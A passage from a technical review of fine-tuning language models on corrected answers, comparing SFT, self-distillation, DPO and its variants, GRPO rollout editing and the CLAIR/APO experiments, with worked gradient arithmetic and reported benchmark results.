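Developers who already have several good answers to each prompt can select one instead of rewriting. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) presents GRAPE, which collects answers from different models and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model about to be trained. The researchers tested it on about 80,800 prompts in mathematics, coding and logic, after filtering the collected answers for correctness. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 after training on the answers GRAPE selected, 38.8 after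 training on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool, and 31.7 after training on three times as many randomly chosen answers. For Qwen2.5-7B the scores, in the same order, were 56.7, 42.9 and 39.4.

A second experiment used 350,400 prompts from public post-training datasets, each with at least two existing answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 when trained on the most likely answers, 32.8 on random ones and 34.2 on all 1.03 million. The best author's answers were therefore not the best training data for every model, and training on more answers did not always improve results.

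A developer could select corrections the same way, by asking for several edits of each bad answer and keeping the most probable one. The edits would need checking first, because the most probable one may leave the mistake in place. Ranking by the probability of the whole answer also favours short answers unless the developer adjusts for length, because each extra token lowers that probability.

### Forgetting with the model's own answers and with others'

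Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on answers it has just produced, while SFT usually trains it on answers from elsewhere. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They tried dozens of settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved at the new skill, its scores on those benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

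The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. To study this with less compute, the team trained a small network to label pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the change in its parameters explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

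Training on the model's own answers keeps the divergence small. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability s. If we remove its wrong answers and scale up the right ones in proportion, an answer that had probability P(y) now has P(y)/s. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is then log(1/s), which is 1.6 if the model was right 20% of the time. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that no distribution that is always correct is closer to the original. If the model instead learns to give one particular corrected answer every time, the divergence equals that answer's NLL under the original model, which is 66 for the 200-token example.

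The toy task also showed that the choice of answers matters more than the choice of algorithm. When the researchers ran SFT on the set of correct labels with the smallest possible KL divergence, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. In principle, a developer could imitate corrected answers without much forgetting if the answers were close enough to the model's own outputs. But the calculation also shows that a developer who relies on the model's own successes has almost no correct answers to keep when s is close to zero, as on the InT problems.

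In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use an outside answer to train a model without having the model copy it. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the question and a good answer as an example. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes its own answer. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A corrected answer could serve as the example.

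The team tested the idea with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a tool-use task. The model solved 42% of the examples alone and all of them as the teacher. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the example answers. The student also did better when it trained on its own answers than when it imitated a fixed set of answers from the same teacher, so the teacher's quality did not account for all of the improvement. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar comparison on programming problems. Imitating the initial teacher's successful answers scored 42.7, compared with 48.8 for training on the student's own attempts. The difference was much smaller on four unrelated measures, where the averages were 41.4 and 42.4.

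SFT can make a model worse when the training answers leave something out, such as reasoning. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers without written reasoning. SFT cut its average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, its output averaged 4,180 tokens and its accuracy rose to 43.7%. Training on corrected outputs could cause the same loss if the editor removes the model's reasoning.

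Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. It did worse than SFT on a three-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to make good use of the examples. Student models also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had not been given any text to refer to. The method did not work well for large changes, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

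### When a likely answer teaches too little

That last limitation supports an objection to all of these methods. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that unlikely answers often contain the new behaviour, so filtering or rewriting them can remove what the model was meant to learn. The gradient also supports their argument, since a token that already has a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.1.

Training on a model's own answers has produced conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, had it generate new answers, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 29.4, compared with 36.8 when they trained on the original dataset, which they attribute to a loss of variety. Setlur and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on correct answers from a fine-tuned version of itself worked about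 as well as training it on twice as many from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They drew 100 samples per problem and kept up to four correct solutions that differed from one another, which may have preserved variety. When they added many more solutions to the same problems, the gains levelled off or reversed, because some solutions reached the right result through wrong steps.

Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly by removing the reference solutions that had replaced failed rewrites, which left 37,483 of 50,000 examples. The general score rose from 43.2 to 43.7, but the mathematics score fell from 21.1 to 20.3. Training on the references had therefore caused a little forgetting and improved mathematics somewhat, although the smaller dataset may account for part of the difference.

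Some researchers keep the unlikely answers and change how much each token counts. Dynamic fine-tuning, or DFT, multiplies each token's loss by its current probability. InfoSFT, the method of Sabbaghi and colleagues, gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability:

weight = p × [log(0.93/0.07) − log(p/(1 − p))]

Above p = 0.93, the formula would be negative, so the weight is zero. They chose 0.93 because it is about a model's average confidence in its own correct answers. Multiplying each weight by 1 − p gives the pull on the target's logit. Only comparisons within a row matter, because developers set the overall scale separately.

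| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| InfoSFT | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

In *Mind the Gap*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.2% with ordinary SFT, 36.6% with DFT on the reference solutions, and 42.0% with DFT on the mixture. But in Diao and colleagues' experiments, DFT lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's mathematics average from 68.3 to 63.5. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that InfoSFT beat both SFT and DFT on mathematics and code across several models.

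Diao and colleagues instead weight each token by entropy, so that tokens count most where the model is undecided. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this kept nearly all of SFT's gain in mathematics and reduced the loss on general tests from 4.6 points to 1.0. Their training answers were another model's solutions, though. In a correction pair, a token that conflicts with the model's confident prediction may be the correction itself. Suppose the model that miscounted the Paris restaurants gave "2" a probability of 0.95, and "3" and four other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy weight would be about 0.09, so the one edit that fixed the count would have little effect on training. Style changes where the model was less sure would count for more. The model may be less confident than this in many of its mistakes, since Jiang and colleagues found that the first differing token in an original answer was typically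 improbable. A developer can check by computing the weights at the edit sites before training.

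## Training on the contrast between original and corrected answers

Preference training treats the corrected answer as chosen and the original as rejected, and widens the gap between their likelihoods. But this gap can widen without making the model more likely to give the corrected answer.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO starts from an older objective, which is to find the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, where β is a constant. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the policy's probability for the answer and π_ref is the reference model's.

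DPO also assumes that a judge prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the *sigmoid*, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The prompt's term cancels in the difference, which leaves a margin m:

m = log [π(corrected)/π_ref(corrected)] − log [π(original)/π_ref(original)]

Loss = −log σ(βm)

Gradient = −β × σ(−βm) × [∇log π(corrected) − ∇log π(original)]

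The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the corrected answer's log probability and lowers the original's. The factor σ(−βm) weights the pair. It is 0.5 before training, when the policy and the reference model are identical and m is zero, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin m grows. The constant β scales the whole step and sets how quickly the weight shrinks.

One advantage of the bracket for correction pairs is that the terms for tokens before the first edit cancel, because those tokens follow the same text in both answers. After the first edit, the terms for unchanged tokens cancel only partly, because the text before them differs. SFT has no such cancellation, and in the 200-token example two thirds of its pull was on tokens that nobody had edited.

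The weight suits them less well. Suppose a corrected answer has 20 edited tokens, to each of which the policy gives a probability of 0.01. Training raises each to 0.05 and leaves the original answer's likelihood unchanged, with β at 0.1. Then:

- Margin: 20 × log 5 = 32.2
- Margin times β: 3.22, which is log 25
- Weight: 1/(1 + 25) = 1/26
- Loss: down from 0.69 to 0.04

The corrected answer is now about 10¹⁴ times as likely as it was at the start, the loss is close to zero, and the pair's weight has fallen to a thirteenth of its initial value. But at each edit site the policy produces the corrected token only 5% of the time. The SFT gradient there would still be nearly at full strength, because 1 − p has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.95.

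The result depends on the number of edited tokens and on β:

| Edited tokens | Probability of each | β | Weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

When a correction changes only one token, DPO keeps updating the policy strongly even after it has learned the correction. The updates shrink early for long edits because the margin adds up small gains over many tokens. A developer can lower β to keep the updates large, but this also weakens the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model.

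Training can also reduce the loss by lowering the probability of the original answer. If 20 of its tokens each fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.1 and the corrected tokens stay at 0.01, the margin is again 32.2 and the weight is again 1/26. At each of those positions, the policy now writes a token other than the original or corrected one 89% of the time, and the pair contains no information about which token that should be.

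### A round of imitation before DPO

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, found this kind of stalling in LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes images and often mentions things that are not in them. The model wrote answers about 4,800 images. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, then scored each sentence for these hallucinations and rewrote the faulty ones with as few changes as possible, using a reference answer.

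The researchers then took 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily and measured the likelihood that the trained models assigned to them. DPO alone had hardly changed these likelihoods. Their remedy, OPA-DPO, adds a short round of SFT on the revised answers and the reference answers before DPO. The resulting model is both the starting point for DPO and its reference model, so DPO begins from a policy that already assigns a fairly high likelihood to the corrections.

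They tested the models on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with lists of the objects in each. The table gives the percentage of descriptions with a hallucination and the percentage of listed objects that the descriptions cover, for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Training | Hallucination, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
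| SFT only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Adding the SFT round cut the hallucination rate from 22.6% to 11.6% in the smaller model and from 27.5% to 12.8% in the larger one. Some of the improvement comes from answers that include less information. Coverage rose with SFT and fell with DPO, and Yang and colleagues describe the final models as slightly conservative, avoiding uncertain claims and leaving out some details.

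DPO alone removed about a third of the smaller model's hallucinations, although it barely changed the probability of the corrected answers. It probably removed them mostly by making the original answers less likely. A developer who looked only at the hallucination rate would conclude that the model had learned the corrections.

The team also measured how far each stage moved the smaller model, using the average KL divergence per token on the revised answers. DPO alone moved it by 0.039. The SFT round moved it by 0.276, and the DPO that followed moved it by another 0.025, less than DPO did alone. SFT therefore caused most of the movement, but the small change DPO made afterward halved the hallucination rate. The full recipe also trains for longer than DPO alone, but extra training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding data helped SFT by itself only a little and helped the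 combination a lot.

### Whether DPO can "never" learn an unlikely answer

Yang and colleagues explain their result with a stronger claim, that DPO can "never" learn an answer to which the reference model gives a probability near zero. They argue that any policy giving such an answer a noticeable probability has a KL divergence that tends to infinity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *P²-DPO* and call learning such answers "mathematically impossible".

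The argument holds for a probability of exactly zero. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that, among the answers in the training data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives zero probability only to those that had zero probability under the reference model. A language model computes its probabilities by exponentiating logits, so none of them is exactly zero.

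The KL penalty is large but finite when the reference model gives a correction a probability near zero. The 20 edited tokens have a joint probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model. A policy that always wrote them would have a KL divergence of 92 at those tokens, or a penalty of 9.2 after multiplying by a β of 0.1. By the formula for the best policy, a correction is as likely as the usual answer when its reward is 9.2 higher. Under DPO's assumption about judges, a reward gap of that size means a judge picks the correction 99.99% of the time. The corrected answer wins every comparison in a set of correction pairs, so the data don't limit how large the reward gap can grow.

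A tiny total probability is also a poor sign that an answer is foreign to the model. Yang and colleagues define an answer as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds some small threshold. But an ordinary 200-token answer with an NLL of 0.3 per token has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, which is also the combined probability of 20 edited tokens with a probability of 0.05 each. The total can therefore be the same whether the improbability is spread over many tokens that the model would readily generate or concentrated in a few places where it strongly favours something else.

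Zhang and colleagues add that the gradient vanishes for such answers, because π/π_ref goes to infinity as π_ref goes to zero. This assumes that π stays fixed, but DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0.5 however unlikely the answer is. The weight falls only as the ratio grows. In the 20-token example, raising the token probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5 would reduce the weight to 1/2,501, about 1/1,250 of its starting value. DPO therefore does learn long, unlikely corrections, but so slowly that a training run of ordinary length may end before it has learned them.

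Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* that when a hallucinated token is the model's first choice, it remains more likely than the correct alternatives after a training step on off-policy data. Their result excludes the token in the training example, so it does not rule out that a corrected token becomes more likely than the hallucinated one when the correction is in the data.

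Both follow-ups build pairs from the model's own answers instead of corrected ones. Yu and colleagues sample several answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier that is given the correct answer judges whether each contains a hallucination. The cleanest answer becomes the chosen one and the worst becomes the rejected one. They repeat this with each updated model. This cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate by 50.8% on one benchmark and by 79.5% on another. But they drop every prompt for which every answer contains a hallucination, which is where a correction would be most useful.

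Zhang and colleagues create pairs of answers by giving the model better and worse views of an image. The model writes the chosen answer from the image plus an enlarged crop of the region it attends to, and the rejected answer from the image with that region partly erased. A second kind of pair contrasts a clean image with a noisy one. Zhang and colleagues describe this data as on-policy by definition because the model wrote all of it, but an answer that was likely with the crop in view may be unlikely without it. They filter the pairs by likelihood under the reference model, which should catch some of these cases.

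### When the corrected answer becomes less likely

Preference training can raise the corrected answer's probability too little, and it can also lower it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this second pattern *likelihood displacement*, though several teams had noticed it before. The chosen answer's probability falls during training, but the rejected answer's falls faster, so the margin between them still grows as intended. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair.

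They reproduced it in a very simple setting. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to reply in one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the favoured tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Favoured token | Rejected token | Probability of favoured token | Among the tokens that gained |
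|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call a shift in probability benign when it goes to a token with the same meaning, as when "Yes" lost probability to "yes". They call it catastrophic when it goes to a token with the opposite meaning. For example, a model trained to say "No" rather than "Never" became more likely to say "Yes". This happened mainly when the favoured and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

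The same thing happened with whole answers. The team wanted to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself, ranked refusals above compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. The model was already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates fell similarly on the test requests.

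Every answer in that experiment came from the model being trained, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement. Displacement is a separate problem from the stalling in OPA-DPO. Correction pairs are at risk of both, because an editor who makes small changes deliberately keeps the two answers similar, and some of the edited tokens may be very unlikely to the model.

Displacement is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where many different answers are acceptable. In mathematics only a few answers are acceptable, so displaced probability nearly always goes to a wrong one. They suggest this is one reason earlier teams found that DPO lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks.

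### Three explanations of displacement

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues attributed a problem with DPO to small *edit distance*, meaning that few insertions, deletions and replacements separate the two answers. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes their observation as a fall in accuracy when DPO trains on such pairs. If they are right, careful, minimal corrections are the riskiest data to use with DPO.

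The gradient shows how this could happen. Suppose a word follows the edit site in both answers, and the policy gives it a probability of 0.9 after the corrected text and 0.6 after the original. DPO raises the word's logit with a strength of 0.1 in the first context and lowers it with a strength of 0.4 in the second. When only a few tokens differ, the model's internal state is nearly the same in both contexts, so the two updates act on much the same parameters. The net update lowers the logit with a strength of 0.3, making the word less likely in the corrected answer too.

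If the words shared by both answers are more probable after the mistake than after the correction, the net pull on their probability is upwards. This may be common in correction pairs, because the editor keeps words that the model wrote to fit its mistake. In the restaurant example, "quite specific" fitted "only 2" better than it fitted 3. Small edit distance therefore makes the two pulls interfere, but it does not determine which is stronger.

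Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset, by edit distance, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Edit distance did not predict displacement. At almost every level the chosen answers became more likely on average, and the few decreases were small. They accept that Pal and colleagues demonstrated the effect in controlled settings and dispute only that it holds generally. However, UltraFeedback's pairs are mostly answers that different models wrote separately, so the test is weaker evidence about pairs in which one answer is an edit of the other.

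Their own explanation looks inside the model. Before each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, its *hidden embedding*, from which it computes the logits. For each answer, they add up the embeddings at all of its tokens, which gives a vector C for the chosen answer and a vector R for the rejected one. Their *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score, is:

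CHES = C · R − C · C

The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way. In the team's simplified analysis of training, the score has a minus sign in the formula for the change in the chosen answer's log probability, so a higher score means more displacement. When they ranked pairs by CHES instead of edit distance, the order of the five groups exactly matched the severity of displacement in all three models. The log probability of the chosen answers fell steeply in groups with high scores and rose in those with low scores.

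Answers with little in common have a strongly negative score, so training strongly pushes up the probability of the chosen one. When a correction changes very little, C and R are almost equal and the score is close to zero. The upward push is then very weak, and small differences decide whether the corrected answer's probability rises or falls.

Length is one of those differences. As a rough illustration, suppose that every token contributes the same vector h. If an editor cuts a 200-token answer to 160, the score is 160 × (200 − 160) = 6,400 times h · h. If the editor expands it to 240, the score is 240 × (200 − 240) = −9,600 times h · h. Corrections that shorten an answer would then be at more risk of displacement than those that lengthen it. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected answer was often longer in high-scoring pairs, and they filter data with a length-adjusted version of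 the score.

The analysis also explains the jump from "No" to "Yes". Each token has a vector, and the model computes the token's logit as the dot product of that vector with the hidden embedding. In the one-token experiments, the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align with the favoured token's vector minus the rejected one's. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they share, including the negation, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

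*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) proposes a third account, meant to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy data makes even the desired answers less likely. It describes a *squeezing effect*, in which training lowers the probability of an answer and most of the freed probability goes to whatever output was already most likely.

Suppose a habitual token has a probability of 0.90 at some position, and the corrected and original tokens have 0.05 each. A step of size 1 that only pushes down the original token lowers its logit by 1 − 0.05 and raises every other token's logit by that token's probability. The probabilities are then 0.97 for the habitual token, 0.01 for the original and 0.02 for the corrected. The corrected token loses more than half its probability even though the step did not push it down directly.

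This matters most when the rejected answer is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the squeezing in vision-language models to such "easy negatives", for which the loss is small but training can still strongly lower the rejected answer's probability. An original answer sampled from the policy can become an easy negative as training makes it less likely, and one written by a different model can be an easy negative from the start.

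Razin and colleagues object that DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. In the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse, with one-token answers and fixed hidden embeddings, this upward push cancels the squeeze. In the example, the terms that changed the habitual token's logit appear in both halves of DPO's bracket and cancel, so that logit does not change. The corrected token's logit moves up one step and the original token's moves down one step, which raises the corrected token's probability from 0.05 to 0.13. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen answer can never lose probability in this setting, so squeezing alone cannot explain displacement there.

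Squeezing could still occur in real models despite this objection, because the cancellation is exact only when both tokens follow the same text, as they do at the first edit. At later tokens the contexts differ, and training also changes the embeddings. CHES has the best evidence of the three accounts because it predicted which groups of ordinary pairs would go wrong. It does not predict in general which answers will gain the lost probability.

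The pairs in a dataset can also interfere with one another. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer and an answer similar in meaning became more likely, while the rejected answer became less likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen answers became less likely. They attribute part of this to related meanings, because an update for one answer also changes the probability of others. Corrections by one editor following one set of instructions resemble each other more than most data does, so this interference could affect them strongly.

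### Holding up the corrected answer's probability

Most remedies change the loss. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note that a policy can make the DPO loss arbitrarily low just by lowering the probability of the rejected answer, whatever happens to the probability of the chosen one. They compare three fixes.

The first adds the chosen answer's NLL to the loss, multiplied by a constant α. The chosen answer's coefficient in the gradient becomes β × σ(−βm) + α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's own. At the end of the 20-token example, it is 260 times as strong. Training at that point is close to plain SFT on corrected answers, which brings back the memorization and forgetting that SFT can cause. A small α avoids this, but Cho and colleagues found that it doesn't fix the problem.

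The second repair is Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive loss, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer's likelihood drops below its value under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that the penalty is large only when the chosen answer's probability is close to zero, and that the policy can still minimise the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero.

Their method, Bounded DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. The mixture cannot reach zero, so lowering the rejected answer's probability further eventually does little to reduce the loss. They prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step. This prevents the chosen answer's probability from collapsing but does not prevent the stalling.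 In the 20-token example, the original answer's likelihood does not change, so Bounded DPO and ordinary DPO give the same weight of 1/26.

OPA-DPO includes a similar safeguard, an extra term that rewards the policy for keeping the corrected and reference answers above their starting likelihood. Without it, the 7B model's hallucination rate rose from 11.6% to 13.2%, and the share of descriptions in which the model got stuck repeating itself rose from 0.6% to 6.7%. The anchored objectives that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed alongside CLAIR also control whether the likelihoods of the original and corrected answers rise or fall.

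Razin and colleagues instead filtered the data, running ordinary DPO on only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The refusal rate went up instead of down, and by more than when they kept all the pairs and added an NLL term. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. The same filter would be awkward for correction data because it would tend to remove the pairs with the smallest edits, and editors usually try to keep edits small.

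### Edited answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has closely related problems when developers edit the answers it trains on. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt, scores each one, and compares each score with the others in the group. This gives each answer an *advantage*, which is positive for better answers and negative for worse ones. GRPO applies an answer's advantage equally to all its tokens.

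In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) edited *rollouts*, the answers sampled during training, to stop models from continuing to reason after they had found the answer. They looked in each rollout for the earliest point where the reasoning contained the correct result and the model could close it properly. They cut everything after that point, inserted a closing line with the result, and had the model write its final response again. Correct edited rollouts scored 1, correct unedited ones scored 0, and wrong ones scored −1.

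On five tests in mathematics, science and programming, this cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average reasoning length from 17,407 tokens to 12,545, while accuracy went from 71.8% to 72.3%. Ordinary GRPO cut it only to 16,739 tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model also used about a quarter fewer reasoning tokens, but its accuracy fell by one point. The team first had to solve two problems that the edits created.

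The first problem concerns the text that the original and corrected answers share. The unedited rollout scores lower than the edited one, and GRPO applies the lower advantage to all of its tokens, including the reasoning that found the answer. The shared opening's contribution to the loss cancels in DPO, but it may not in GRPO, because each advantage depends on the whole group and each rollout's loss is averaged over its own length. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded the unedited rollout's shared opening from the loss. When they included it, the models shortened the reasoning before the answer as well, and accuracy later declined.

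The second problem affects the new tokens. To keep updates small, GRPO *clips* the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the rollout was sampled. In the team's ordinary GRPO runs, the upper limit was 1.28. Once a favoured token passes the limit, its gradient is zero. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.0128, while one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it, because even a probability of 1 gives a ratio of only 1.11. The first tokens after an edit often had very low probabilities under the old policy, so clipping removed the training signal where the model had something new to learn. As in the 20-token DPO example, training stopped raising a token's probability after a large relative gain, while the token was still rare.

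Wei and colleagues changed the clipping so that the gradient shrinks instead of vanishing beyond the limit. With their limit of 1.10, a token whose probability has grown fivefold still receives 22% of the unclipped gradient. When they put ordinary clipping back, the models took longer to learn to stop.

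## What comparisons of preference data show

To separate the benefit of editing from that of a better author, researchers have compared a stronger model's revisions with its fresh answers.

### Revisions against fresh answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made this comparison by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. In the table, "shared tokens" is the proportion of a pair's distinct tokens that occur in both answers. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

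| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers from other models | The other one | 18% | 1,203 |

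The team told GPT-4-turbo to copy everything it did not correct and discarded revisions that changed the length too much, leaving about 29,000 pairs. Even so, the edit distance between an original and its revision was 88% of the distance between two separate Llama answers. The revisions were extensive, like that of the restaurant answer, so the results may not hold for pairs in which only a number changes.

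The team tried five objectives on each dataset: SFT on the chosen answers, DPO, a version of KTO (another preference method), and two versions of their own method, anchored preference optimization (APO). They trained for 18 epochs, or passes over the data, and tested the checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a set of 988 difficult questions from existing benchmarks. Llama scored 41.45% before training.

The revisions gave the largest improvement, 7.65 points with the version called APO-zero, but only 0.55 with DPO. The best gains from the judged datasets were 4.65 points with Llama's own answers and 2.70 with those of other models. With GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers, even the best DPO checkpoint scored 5.00 points lower than the model before this training, and the best APO-zero checkpoint scored 1.70 points lower. SFT on the same fresh answers raised the score by 2.45 points, so the damage came from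 training on the contrast between them and Llama's answers, not from imitating them.

### What APO-zero adds

DPO only asks for the corrected answer to gain on the original, so it can succeed while both become less likely. APO-zero gives each answer its own target. Write r for β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. APO-zero's loss is then:

APO-zero = −σ(r(corrected)) + σ(r(original))

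APO-zero weights its push on the corrected answer by σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), where r is that answer's own value, so changes to the original don't affect the push. Suppose the original becomes so unlikely that the margin times β reaches 3.22, as in the earlier 20-token example, while the corrected answer stays as likely as before. DPO's push on the corrected answer falls to a thirteenth of its initial strength, but APO-zero's remains at full strength.

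APO-zero helps less with stalling. If the whole margin comes from the corrected answer becoming more likely, APO-zero's push drops to 15% of its initial strength, compared with 8% for DPO. It also can't guarantee that the corrected answer becomes more likely, because updates for other text change the same parameters.

The other version, APO-down, suits pairs whose chosen answer is worse than what the model would write itself. It lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one's more. About 80% of the chosen answers in the off-policy dataset came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and APO-down was the best objective on that dataset.

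### The same likelihood curves for help and harm

The team also tracked the likelihoods of 100 held-out pairs from each dataset during training. Llama's own answers started with a high likelihood and all others with a low one, including GPT-4-turbo's revisions, which kept much of Llama's text. In CLAIR, the original answer therefore started out much more likely than the corrected one. Training narrowed the gap in log-likelihood, but the original was still more likely afterwards. The benchmark score rose anyway, so a model can benefit from corrections even if it still assigns a higher likelihood to its own first attempts.

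The likelihood curves for CLAIR looked very similar to those for the fresh answers, even though CLAIR gave the best result in the study and the fresh answers made the model worse under every objective except SFT. A developer who watched only these likelihoods, on held-out pairs of the same kind, could not have told which run was going well.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the different results to irrelevant differences within the fresh pairs, which a contrastive objective can use as easily as real improvements. The curves show how well the model separates the answers, but not which features it uses.

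DPO's likelihood curves may also explain why it gained so little from the revisions. Early in training it behaved like APO-zero, but later it resembled APO-down, and both answers became less likely. On CLAIR, this means the model moved away from corrected answers that were better than its own.

### How firm the CLAIR result is

The 7.65-point gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which the team chose by its score on the same benchmark. The average gain over all 18 was 2.93 points. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, although the team treated the other datasets the same way.

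Revisions led judged on-policy answers by 3.0 points. On a test of 988 questions, the sampling error of a single score near 45% is about 1.6 points, so this lead is not large. It was smaller on a second version of MixEval-Hard with different questions. With objectives that treat each answer separately instead of in pairs, on-policy answers were ahead on the first version of the test (4.35 points against 3.75), and revisions were barely ahead on the second (5.80 against 5.60).

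The gain was also uneven, with about 4 of the 7.65 points coming from trivia questions, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Models trained on judged on-policy answers scored higher than models trained on revisions on both MMLU and a reading test.

On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, on-policy answers did better overall. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues doubt that AlpacaEval's adjustment for length works when a model always writes longer answers than the reference model. They cite the model they fine-tuned on fresh answers, which wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than before. This is a reason to be cautious about the benchmark, but it doesn't account for the on-policy result. Neither test measures how often the trained model repeats the kinds of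 mistake that GPT-4-turbo corrected.

### Editing one answer toward the other

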